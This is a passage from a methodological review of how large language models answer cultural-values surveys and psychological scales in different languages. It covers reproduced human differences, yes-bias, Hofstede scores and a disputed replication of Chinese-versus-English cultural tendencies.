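For Arabic, the language shift is 1.89 − 2.79 = −0.90. The human difference is 1.03 − 2.30 = −1.27, so the reproduced difference is −0.90 / −1.27 = 0.71. The survey gap is still 1.89 − 1.03 = +0.86, which means the models gave religion much less importance in Arabic than Egyptians do. Their answer in Chinese was only 0.18 points from the Chinese average.

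The models rated religion about as important in Hindi as in English, and 1.14 points less important than Indians do. But when the researchers asked in English for an Indian person's answer, the models rated religion even more important than Indians do. The models had information about religion in India but didn't use it when only the language changed. Turkish followed the same pattern, with a reproduced difference of 0.09 when only the language changed and 0.76 when the prompt was in English and named the country.

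These averages hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1.67 in Hindi, close to the Indian average, while DeepSeek answered 3.92. DeepSeek also rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00), the reverse of the human difference. GPT-4o exaggerated the human difference, answering 1.11 in Arabic and 4.00 in Chinese. Whether a user's language brings the answer closer to local opinion or further from it therefore depends on the model.

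### Happiness and the ideal job

Hofstede's questionnaire includes "Are you a happy person?", with answers from 1 (always) to 5 (never). When only the prompt's language changed, the models averaged 1.91 in Hindi, 2.34 in English and 3.62 in Chinese. This doesn't look like cultural adaptation, since 91% of Chinese people told Ipsos they were happy. When the researchers instead wrote the prompts in English and named the country, the averages for India and China were almost the same (2.52 and 2.54). The wording of the Chinese question may have led the models to report less happiness, although the study did not test this.

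Four questions about the ideal job make up Hofstede's individualism score. They ask about the importance of job security, time for personal or home life, interesting work, and a job that family and friends respect. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, give the formula from Hofstede's manual:

**Individualism** = 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respect from family and friends − interesting work) + constant

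Low answers mean high importance, so the score rises when personal time and interesting work matter more than security and other people's respect. Hofstede has published national scores but not the average answers to each question, so the gap between countries' survey answers to a single question is unknown. Differences between countries' scores are easier to compare than the scores themselves, because the constant cancels out. The models' scores below use the average answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values* and leave out the constant.

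| | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's published score | 20 | 48 | 91 |
| Models, country's language | 52.5 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Models, English with country named | −7.7 | 9.5 | 73.5 |

If the published scores are in the same units, prompting in Chinese reproduced 42% of the difference between China and the United States, while prompting in Hindi reproduced only 2% of the difference between India and the United States. Naming the country in an English prompt raised these figures to 114% and 149%, so the models exaggerated both differences. *LLMs and Cultural Values* lists a weight of 25 instead of 35 for the second half of the formula. Using 25 would lower the figure for Chinese to 28%, but changing the language would still reproduce much less of the difference than naming the country.

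Most of the change came from one question, about the importance of having a job that family and friends respect. The models rated this 2.95 in Hindi, close to the 2.88 in English, but 1.71 when asked in English to answer as an Indian person. Their rating for time for personal life changed much less, from 1.23 in Hindi to 1.41 with the English prompt that named India.

### DeepSeek and other newer models

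Luther and Brown gave the same questionnaire to two versions of DeepSeek and four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, in English and Chinese. They asked about "the average person" instead of the model itself. For each country, they added up the differences between the model's scores and the published scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. They called a total of up to 90 points strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 soft alignment.

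Switching from English to Chinese reduced the six models' combined distance from China by 15.2%, from 1,349.75 to 1,145.25. Naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 29.8%, to 947.75, while doing both reduced it only to 1,059. This ranking matches the correlations across countries in the larger study. Even in Chinese, the models were closer to the United States (867.75) than to China, and both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States under every prompt. The exception was GPT-4.1, which in Chinese was only 89.25 points from China, the one strong alignment with China in the study.

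In a second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models with six countries and varied only the country framing. Five models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. Naming India reduced the models' total distance from India by 22.3%, but naming France increased their distance from France by 13.6% and moved them closer to the United States. When the prompt named Japan, the models gave little importance to keeping time free, which put their indulgence scores below Japan's published score. In the larger study, the models also gave leisure less importance for Japan than for any other country, though still more than Japanese people give it.

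Middling answers can look like alignment when it is measured by total distance on Hofstede's dimensions. A model that scored exactly 50 on all six dimensions for every country would be 70 points from India's published scores and 79 from Iran's, both strong alignments, but 109 from those of the United States, 141 from Japan's and 159 from China's. This effect could explain why GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 appeared closest to Iran in the second study, and it makes China and Japan look especially hard to match. It can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 52 points from the United States.

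The totals also vary between the two studies. When DeepSeek-V3 was prompted in English with no country specified, its distance from the United States was 68.5 in the first study and 97.1 in the second, which changed the alignment from strong to soft. The researchers used 20 completed questionnaires per condition in the first study and 50 in the second, and set the constants in the formulas separately for each study.

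### How far fixed-option answers can be trusted

Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer options can change models' answers considerably. *LLMs and Cultural Values* always presented the options in the same order, and its questions about importance listed the greatest importance first. A model that tended to pick the first option would therefore appear to value family, friends, leisure and work highly, so high ratings for these four are weak evidence of what a model treats as a good life. Yes-bias, a tendency to agree with whatever is asked, could also inflate the ratings.

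Differences between languages are more reliable because the options were in the same order in every language, but only the large differences are convincing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers on religion differed by 0.51 between Arabic and Chinese, more than four times the standard deviation between countries (0.114) that Khan and colleagues used for comparison. The difference between Hindi and English was only 0.03. For leisure, the answers varied by only 0.13 across all 11 countries, so changing the order of the options might move them as much as changing the country. Even the religion results are somewhat uncertain, because about 20% of the replies to that question were unusable with language alone.

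The resemblance to Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan is harder to explain as a side effect of the format. The models gave homosexuality a high rating and parents beating children a low one (1.40) on the same ten-point scale, so a simple preference for high or low numbers could not have produced both. The advantage of naming a country in English over changing the language also holds up well on average, appearing in two questionnaires and with two measures of closeness. Naming a country can still backfire, as it did for Japan and France.

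All of these results come from prompts that ask for a number, and the larger study told the models not to explain their answers. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five models' answers in English were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but it cautions against generalising from survey answers to other uses. A model that picks the same number in Hindi and English might still give different advice to someone deciding whether to move back in with their parents.

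## Yes-or-no questions and rating scales on money, happiness and optimism

A yes-or-no question limits a model's answer even more than a survey scale does. In *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, Hirose and Uchida (2025) asked two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 436 two-choice questions in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. Of the questions, 169 concern tasks that people readily hand over to AI. The other 267 come mostly from lists of debate topics, and some are about money, friendship and happiness. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to give its opinion as "Yes." or "No." only. They asked each question ten times, and the model had no memory of its earlier answers.

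They count a yes as 1, a no as −1 and a neutral reply as 0, and average the ten replies:

**Bias score** = (number of yes replies − number of no replies) / 10

A score of 1 means the model always answered yes, and −1 means it always answered no. Eight yeses and two noes give 0.6. Neutral replies move a score towards 0, and models give them more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o mini gave 247 neutral replies out of 5,390 in French and none in Japanese.

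Comparisons such as "Which is better, A or B?" don't fit a yes-or-no format. The researchers split 103 of them into two questions, "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?", and asked each one separately. Their appendix then merges the two results, in effect like this:

**Merged score** = [score for "A better than B" − score for "B better than A"] / 2

Each question in this table is a merged pair. A score of 1 means the model consistently took the side stated in the first column.

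| Question | Model | Japanese | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money matters more than time | GPT-4o mini | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | Gemini | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A world with money is happier than one without | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| | Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better lonely and rich than popular and poor | GPT-4o mini | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| | Gemini | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
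| Rather rich than popular | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| | Gemini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A loved job with low pay beats a disliked job with high pay | GPT-4o mini | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gemini | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Salary matters more than job satisfaction | GPT-4o mini | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The models mostly rank time above money in every language. The answers that vary most by language are GPT-4o mini's on whether money makes for a happier world, which range from 1 in Japanese to −0.5 in French.

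It is hard to read a Japanese view of life into these numbers, partly because models can shift in opposite directions. Switching from English to Japanese changes the score on being lonely and rich by +1 for GPT-4o mini and −1 for Gemini. The wording of a question also matters as much as the language. In English, GPT-4o mini always chooses being rich over being popular, but it also always chooses being popular and poor over being lonely and rich, a swing across the whole scale on nearly the same trade-off. In Japanese, it chooses a job one loves over a well-paid one, yet shows no preference between salary and job satisfaction.

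Hirose and Uchida did not ask people the same questions, so neither the survey gap nor the reproduced difference can be calculated. GPT-4o mini's answers on the happier world moved in the right direction if Japanese people are keener on money than French people, and away from both populations if they aren't.

### Yes to both

Many of the zeros come from a model giving the same answer to both halves of a pair. GPT-4o mini in Japanese often answered yes to both, while Gemini often answered no to both. Both patterns produce a merged score of zero, and so does an even mix of yeses and noes. The appendix doesn't list the halves separately, so readers can't tell which of these produced a particular zero.

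A model that rates money and time as equally important should answer no to both "Is money more important?" and "Is time more important?". Answering yes to both is a contradiction and suggests yes-bias.

The study's own chi-square tests only partly support the diagnosis. In Japanese, GPT-4o mini nearly always said no to unusually few questions (p = 0.01), but the number to which it nearly always said yes was not unusual (p = 0.42), so the habit may mainly be that it gives fewer firm noes.

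The question "Do you want to become a celebrity?" shows how yes-bias can be mistaken for a cultural difference. GPT-4o mini scored 0.6 in Japanese and −1 in the other three languages. Someone expecting an interdependent answer could easily explain the gap by saying that other people's regard counts for more in Japan and that the model learned this from Japanese text. But the question has no reversed version to check whether the model was more inclined to answer yes in Japanese.

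Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple equation that shows what is missing. On a scale from −1 to 1, it becomes:

**Score on a question** = preference + yes-bias

**Score on its reverse** = −preference + yes-bias

Half the difference between the two scores gives the preference, which is the merged score above, and half their sum gives the yes-bias. The first score alone can't separate preference from yes-bias. The Japanese result could come from a preference of 0.6 with no yes-bias, or from a yes-bias of 0.6 with no preference.

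In a second round of the experiment, Hirose and Uchida repeated every question with an added line in which the user stated the opposite opinion to the model's usual answer. In Japanese, the user therefore said "No" about becoming a celebrity. A model that deferred to users would have moved towards no, and one with a firm view would not have changed its answer, but GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.6 to 1. The same thing happened on whether athletes should go to the limit in search of victory, where the Japanese score rose from 0.2 to 1. A habit of saying yes explains this better than a preference for fame. In Spanish and French, where the user said "Yes", the celebrity score went from −1 to 1, so the added line removed the difference from Japanese.

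Two questions about social media followers fit the same pattern. GPT-4o mini scored 1 in Japanese and −0.9 in English when asked whether it is better to have a large number of followers, a question that also has no reversed partner. It scored −0.9 in Japanese and −1 in English when asked whether many followers are better than many friends, which does have a reversed partner.

### Which way models lean

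In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites an estimate that people lean towards agreement by roughly 10%. Braun gave five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, first as a choice between two labels such as "valid" and "void", then as yes-or-no questions. The models leaned the other way in English, where the yes-or-no form raised the number of answers on the "no" side by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, which contradicts their other answers. The German and Polish answers showed no clear pattern.

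Newer models lean towards no in Japanese as well. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. They asked opposite questions about the same short moral stories, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. An unbiased model would say yes to half of these questions. All eight models said yes less often than that in all six languages, and the average bias reported works out to a yes rate of about 39%. GPT-4o mini's yeses in Japanese are therefore not an effect the language has on every model, although the questions in the two studies were very different.

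Models can show the opposite habit on rating scales. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models answering a personality questionnaire agreed with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points. Because the direction of the bias varies with the model and the format, researchers can't subtract a standard correction and have to ask each question in both its original and reversed forms.

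Adding "not" to a yes-or-no question can make the answer ambiguous. In Japanese, answering *hai* ("yes") to a neutral question such as "Do you not agree?" normally means that the speaker doesn't agree. English speakers may use either "yes" or "no" to mean this. Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each model's reply with the sentence that followed it. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, some models said yes to mean that they opposed the act, while others said yes to mean that they didn't.

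Answers to at least one question in Hirose and Uchida's list are hard to compare across languages. On "Is lying not necessarily a bad thing?", both models scored 1 in English, while in Japanese GPT-4o mini scored −0.8 and Gemini −1. These could be opposite opinions, or the same opinion expressed with "yes" in one language and "no" in the other, and there is no way to tell which from one-word replies.

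### Grammar or culture

Hirose and Uchida also correlated the answers in each pair of languages across all the questions.

| Languages | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and English | 0.636 | 0.753 |
| Japanese and Spanish | 0.582 | 0.749 |
| Japanese and French | 0.636 | 0.791 |
| English and Spanish | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| English and French | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| Spanish and French | 0.836 | 0.889 |

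Answers in Japanese differ most from the rest for both models, and answers in Spanish and French are the most alike. The researchers conclude that the structure of a language influences the answers more than the culture behind it. They argue that Spanish and French are both Romance languages, and that a shared culture is unlikely to explain why English, Spanish and French agree, because people speak them in many countries with different cultures.

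Japanese survey answers resemble Western ones, which gives this view some support, since human opinion alone wouldn't obviously make Japanese differ from the other three languages. But the correlations can't isolate the effect of grammar, because Japanese also differs from the others in its script, the amount of training text available and how closely a translation can follow the original. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found the same cluster of English, French and Spanish in models' judgements of political figures, and that finding is ambiguous for the same reasons.

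The difference between the two models counts against a purely grammatical explanation. The three language pairs that include Japanese average 0.19 lower than the other three for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.09 lower for Gemini. Japanese grammar is the same for both models, so at least half of GPT-4o mini's gap must have another source, and its Japanese yes-bias is an obvious candidate. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that answers become more alike across languages as models get larger and more accurate, which grammar can't explain either. The choice of model also made more difference than the choice of language in Huang and colleagues' data, where one model's judgements in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, against 0.81 for two models in the same language.

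A better test would use languages that are far apart in structure but belong to neighbouring cultures. The mixed-feelings study described below comes close, and its result goes against Hirose and Uchida. It looked for pairs of languages in which a model's answers were statistically similar. Across five models, it found ten such matches among Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Vietnamese, and five among English, German, French and Spanish. Japanese and Vietnamese matched in three models despite their very different grammars, while French and Spanish matched in none. These matches don't prove cultural knowledge, because models with little training text in the Asian languages might fail to tell them apart.

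### Optimism in eight languages

Rating scales from psychology raise the same questions on a finer scale. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 777 questions from 21 psychological scales in eight languages. To reduce refusals, the prompt told each model to play someone taking a psychological test and to answer from its authentic feelings. This raised the share of valid replies from 70% to 90%. The researchers express each language shift as a percentage of the highest possible score:

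**Deviation** = average of (score in the language − score in English) / highest possible score × 100%

On the Life Orientation Test, which measures optimism against pessimism, the models scored 6.4% lower in Japanese than in English and 5.8% lower in German. If the top answer is worth 5 points, the drop is about 0.3 points per statement. This is close to the shift between Lithuanian and English in *Plausible but Not Valid*, which used a questionnaire for employees and wasn't designed to find a cultural difference. As a side effect, the role-playing prompt itself moved scores by an average of 3.3% upwards or 2.1% downwards.

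Yes-bias is less likely to explain the optimism shifts, because the test mixes optimistic and pessimistic statements, so the bias should mostly cancel out. It could still distort results from scales without that balance. When Meyer and colleagues gave personality scales to 56 models, this kind of response habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Translation may also have caused some of the optimism shifts. Xie and colleagues used machine translation, and two researchers checked a sample of it.

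The examples were also selected from 784 possible shifts (112 subscales in seven languages besides English), some of which would be sizeable by chance or because of clumsy wording. The largest, +20.2% in Arabic on how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love, is easier to believe as a cultural effect, since models in the survey comparison also rated religion as more important in Arabic than in English.

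Xie and colleagues attribute the shifts to regional differences in the training text, but they have no human scores for any of the languages. The nearest figures come from the Global Flourishing Study, where Germany scored almost the same as the United States and Japan scored well below both. If optimism followed flourishing, which is only a guess, the models' Japanese answers would have moved in the right direction, but there would be little difference between Germans and Americans to explain the German shift.

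### Mixed feelings: an early comparison with people

One older study, *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), did have human results to compare with. It repeated a 2010 survey in which Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth asked Japanese and American participants how they would feel in situations such as succeeding where someone else fails. The Japanese participants were more likely to report good and bad feelings together after a success, for example being happy while also worrying about troubling others. Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues ran the survey 80 times per language on five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and checked the answers for seven differences between the Japanese and American participants.

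Of the 35 results, 16 matched the human difference, 14 went significantly in the opposite direction and 5 showed no significant difference, which is little better than chance. Four of the five models reproduced the mixture of happiness and fear of troubling others, but none reproduced the broader tendency to feel good and bad at once, and one reversed it.

The human benchmark has weaknesses too. That broader tendency was only marginally significant (p < 0.1) in the original study. Dudy and colleagues also had ChatGPT write new situations, and some of these state outright that the event leaves "you" with mixed emotions, so the language of the prompt has little left to change. There were no human results for the other six languages in their study, so the similarity among the East Asian languages can't show whether the models' answers resemble those of Koreans or Vietnamese.

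The researchers then asked the models to answer as a Japanese or an American participant, in both languages. Answers in the same language were more alike than answers with the same stated nationality, which the researchers take as a sign that language had the stronger effect. But in all five models, answers to Japanese prompts that stated no nationality did not resemble answers to Japanese prompts that asked for a Japanese participant. The two should have been the same if the models had fully adapted to the language of the prompt.

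## Self and family in Chinese and English: a published effect and a disputed replication

One of the clearest published claims that models adapt to the prompt language comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025). Their paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reports that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE put more weight on the group when prompted in Chinese and more on the individual in English. In October 2025, Sun and Wang reported in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that eight models gave almost the same answers in both languages. Both results could be right, because the two teams asked very different questions.

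Lu and colleagues used ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205 and gpt-4-1106-preview, a late-2023 version of GPT-4. For each measure they collected 100 replies in English and 100 in Chinese, resetting the model between replies so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Their main comparison changes the language without naming a country, so it measures the language shift directly.

### What the scales ask

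Four of their seven tasks concern the self and other people. Three are rating scales and one uses pictures.

- Two scales measure collectivism, the view that the group comes before the individual. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives two of the statements that the models rated. One is about respecting the group's decisions, and the other reads "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties".
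- The individual–collective primacy scale asks whose interests should come first when a person's goals conflict with the group's. Someone might have to choose, for example, between a promotion elsewhere and a team that needs them.
- The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale shows pairs of circles, from fully separate to almost completely overlapping. The model picks the pair that best represents a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues.

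None of these mentions happiness, unlike the interdependent happiness scale that psychologists use with people, but they matter for the good life because they measure what a person may reasonably give up for others. The psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, quoted in Matsumoto (1999), describe the interdependent self as becoming meaningful within a larger social context. On that view, someone who turns down a job abroad to stay near ageing parents may lose income but keeps part of who they are.

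The word "group" is vague, though, and could mean a family, a company or a circle of friends. Someone who defers to colleagues in a meeting might still move away from their parents. A related scale, reproduced in the Fetzer Institute's *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, is closer to the dilemma. It includes a statement about a duty to take care of one's family even when that means giving up what one wants.

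### How large the effect was

In Chinese, both GPT and ERNIE gave more collectivist ratings and chose circles with more overlap. Their answers also differed as Lu and colleagues had predicted on the three remaining tasks, which concerned reasoning. In Chinese, the models more often explained behaviour by circumstances than by personality, were more likely to reject a logically valid but absurd conclusion, and expected more change in the future.

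In Dolan (2026), *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, Zhang and Lu describe the effects as "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That normally means a Cohen's d of at least about 0.5. In a study of people, the standard deviation used to calculate d reflects how much individuals disagree, but in a study of one model it reflects how much the model's answers vary when researchers repeat the prompt. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, the standard deviation is tiny, so even a small shift produces a large d. For example, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models how often they would ideally feel calm and similar emotions, on a scale that ends at 5. The averages were 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese, a difference of only 0.21 points, but d is 0.92, which would count as a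 large effect.

Yes-bias could also have contributed. Agreeing with either of the two sample statements counts as interdependent, so a model that agrees more readily in Chinese would score as more interdependent in Chinese. But yes-bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both models also chose circles that overlapped more in the Chinese version of the picture task, which doesn't involve agreeing with anything.

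Lu and colleagues used earlier research on Chinese and American people to predict the direction of the shift, but not its size. The human difference may be smaller than the textbook contrast suggests. Yuki and Takemura (2014) describe a large review by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, which found that people in supposedly individualist cultures are also highly group-oriented. If so, a model that became much more collectivist in Chinese would exaggerate the human difference, and the model's reproduced difference would be above 1.

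### Choosing a slogan

Lu and colleagues also asked GPT to advise an insurance company on two slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". It leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. The researchers ran similar tests for other products, including toothbrushes.

This test resembles ordinary use more than a rating scale does, and a tendency to agree can't determine the result. But a recommendation to an advertiser is partly a prediction about customers. A human consultant asked in Chinese would probably assume that the customers were Chinese, and might recommend the family slogan while personally caring more about independence. The result fits the idea that GPT uses the prompt language as a clue about the audience. It is weaker evidence of how GPT would advise a user weighing a career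 against their parents.

### Answering as a Chinese person

In an exploratory analysis, Lu and colleagues kept the prompt in English and added "You are an average person born and living in China." The model's answers became more interdependent and more like those it gave in Chinese. Full adaptation would produce this pattern, but so would a stereotype of Chinese people that the model applied in response to both the Chinese prompt and the added sentence.

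The effects of the two cues differed more in the tests by Luther and Brown, where naming China in English moved the models about twice as far towards China's scores as switching to Chinese did. When they asked GPT-4 in English and named no country, its scores were closer to China's (127.75 points away) than to those of the United States (191.75). Telling it to answer as an American roughly reversed the two distances. These results show that a model can become more interdependent in Chinese without having given typically American answers in English. They don't contradict Lu and colleagues, because individualism is only one of the six dimensions behind these totals.

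It can also be wrong to assume that a user who writes in English is American. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points to Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English but the culture is collectivist. If a model's English answers lean individualist, they could be further from local opinion in these countries than its Chinese answers.

### Eight models and new questions

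Sun and Wang accept that Lu and colleagues observed a difference but dispute that it reflects a stable cultural tendency. They object that two models and as few as four questions per task can't support a general conclusion. They also say that Lu and colleagues withheld their test items and prompts, which made an exact replication impossible.

The number of questions matters because even a hundred replies to one question don't show whether other questions about the same value would give the same result.

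Sun and Wang therefore wrote new questions, 30 to 60 per experiment in each language, and published them with their data. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They set the temperature to 0 and required a short reason for every answer. The table shows the language shift in the four main experiments, where a positive number means a higher score in Chinese.

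| Experiment | What the models judged | Average shift | Models with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely a situation is to improve, from 0 to 1 | +0.005 | DeepSeek (+0.025), Qwen (+0.015) |
| 2 | Causes of someone's behaviour, from 1 to 7 | +0.023 | Qwen (+0.567), GPT-4.1 (−0.183), ERNIE (−0.175) |
| 3 | Whether a conclusion is acceptable, yes or no | 0.000 | None |
| 4 | How a relationship will develop, from 1 to 7 | −0.004 | GPT-4.1 (+0.23), Kimi (−0.30) |

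None of the average shifts is statistically significant. Claude, Gemini and Grok did not shift significantly in any experiment. In a small additional task with four sets of circles, only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages, as it had in the original study. GPT-4.1 made the same choices in both, unlike the older GPT-4.

Sun and Wang claim that no model shows a consistent cultural tendency and that language has a minimal effect. These results support the first claim better than the second. Eight models in four experiments give 32 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should make one or two of them significant, and seven were. Some of the seven shifts were in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the averages. In the second experiment, Qwen shifted by more than half a point, but the overall average shift was only 0.023.

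Sun and Wang also understate one result. They write that the first experiment found no language effect among the Chinese models, but they report a p-value of 0.021 for those four models together, below their own threshold of 0.05. The shift was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it has little practical importance.

### What the replication left untested

The largest problem is that the new questions barely cover self and group. Sun and Wang present their first experiment as a replication of the three rating scales, but in their sample question the model estimates how likely the relationship between two people in conflict is to improve. An optimist and a pessimist could answer this differently while agreeing about what people owe their families. The fourth experiment also concerns how relationships change, and the second and third concern explanation and logic. Only the four circle questions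 directly repeat a measure of how close the self is to others, and Sun and Wang considered four too few for a statistical test.

In the second experiment, the prompt told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction in English made GPT's answers resemble its Chinese ones, so their results suggest that the prompt's language would make little difference with this instruction.

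The instructions probably made the answers more alike in other ways. In their published example, Sun and Wang tell the models to rely only on the scenario, to make no assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral midpoint if the scenario gives too little information. A model that adapts to the prompt language assumes something about the user's background, so the example discourages the behaviour that the experiment was meant to detect.

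Sun and Wang asked for reasons to encourage more deliberate answers, but this may have had less effect than they intended. In their example, the model writes the score before the reason, and because a language model produces its reply in order, the reason can't change the score. The requirement could still have affected the score indirectly, because the instruction to cite details of the scenario was already in the prompt.

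Setting the temperature to 0 hides some shifts as well. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering 4 and a 20% chance of answering 5 in English, and the chances are 55% and 45% in Chinese. Its average answer over many runs would be 4.20 in English and 4.45 in Chinese, but at temperature 0 it would answer 4 in both languages. A hundred sampled replies per language, as in the original study, could reveal the difference. Sun and Wang's design can detect a shift only if it changes which answer is most probable.

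The third experiment is hard to interpret for another reason. The methods section describes 30 logical arguments, some with conclusions that favour collectivist values, but the results section compares accuracy on knowledge tasks, such as recalling facts, with accuracy on reasoning tasks. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages 86.7% to 93.3% of the time, but it isn't clear what kind of question they were answering.

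### How much a non-significant result rules out

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both scored 0.23 points higher in Chinese. The shift was statistically significant for GPT-4.1 (p = 0.017) but not for Gemini (p = 0.09), whose answers varied more from question to question. Gemini's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to +0.50, so its result is compatible with no shift but also with a shift of half a point.

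The averages across all eight models are more precise. In the first experiment, the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.002 to +0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average shift of even 2% of the scale is unlikely for these models and questions. This is evidence against a general effect of language on how much improvement the models expect. It can't show whether the models would also agree across languages on what adult children owe their parents.

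Sun and Wang sent their objections to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which declined them. According to their paper, the journal said the critique neither clarified the original study nor challenged its conclusions enough. Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Dolan's article came out three months after the critique and doesn't mention it. In the article, Zhang and Lu advise caution about applying their findings to other models or versions, which is close to Sun and Wang's central complaint that results from GPT and ERNIE don't generalise.

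The dispute also illustrates a warning from Khan and colleagues, whose case study showed that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural alignment. A more decisive test would give both the old and the newer models the original scales, along with reversed versions of each statement. It would leave out any instruction about nationality and collect many replies at a normal temperature.

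### Excitement, calm and asking for help

Hu and colleagues came closer to the original conditions. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 psychological tasks in both languages, running each model 100 times per language at a temperature of 1. They did not use the collectivism scales but included a task about the causes of a colleague's lateness. In Chinese, the models gave more weight to collective causes than in English (3.05 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 7) and less to individual ones (4.68 against 4.74). Both shifts are in the direction Lu and colleagues reported, but very small.

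In another task, the language of the prompt had opposite effects on the two models, and these nearly cancelled out in the average. The models had to choose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians tend to pair things by relationship (seagull and sky), while Americans tend to pair them by category (seagull and dog). GPT-4o scored higher for relational pairing in Chinese than in English (8.90 against 7.30), consistent with this human pattern, but ERNIE scored lower (5.30 against 6.78). The average across both models was therefore almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04).

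Two of the tasks are directly about an ideal life. In earlier research on people, Americans wanted to feel excited more often than Chinese people did, while Chinese people valued calm more. Hu and colleagues told the models to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally have each of 39 feelings.

| Ideal feelings | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement and similar feelings | 4.12 | 4.52 |
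| Calm and similar feelings | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Calm minus excitement | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Ratings for excitement are higher in English, as expected, but so are ratings for calm, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Subtracting the excitement rating from the calm rating partly corrects for a tendency to give higher ratings in English. The preference for calm is then 0.19 points stronger in Chinese, the same direction as among people. But the correction isn't reliable here, because ERNIE gave calm the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 English runs. If the scale had gone higher, the English preference for calm might have been just as strong.

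The open question "What is your ideal state?" produced a similar pattern. English answers averaged more excitement words than Chinese answers (1.50 against 0.44) and more calm words (2.83 against 1.90). Excitement words made up 35% of the combined total in English and 19% in Chinese, which again matches the human difference. But ERNIE produced nearly all the excitement words, averaging 1.88 per answer against 0.06 for GPT-4o. The example prompt for this question doesn't ask the model to imagine being a person, so GPT-4o may have described the ideal state of a computer program.

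On some other subjects, answers differ more, and more consistently, between Chinese and English. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about whether seeking psychological help would lower a person's opinion of themselves. Both models expressed more stigma in Chinese. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20. The same was true on a scale designed for health professionals. A user who asks in Chinese whether to see a therapist might therefore get a more discouraging answer than one who asks in English, although questionnaire scores don't show what either model would advise.

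## Open questions on children, work and parents

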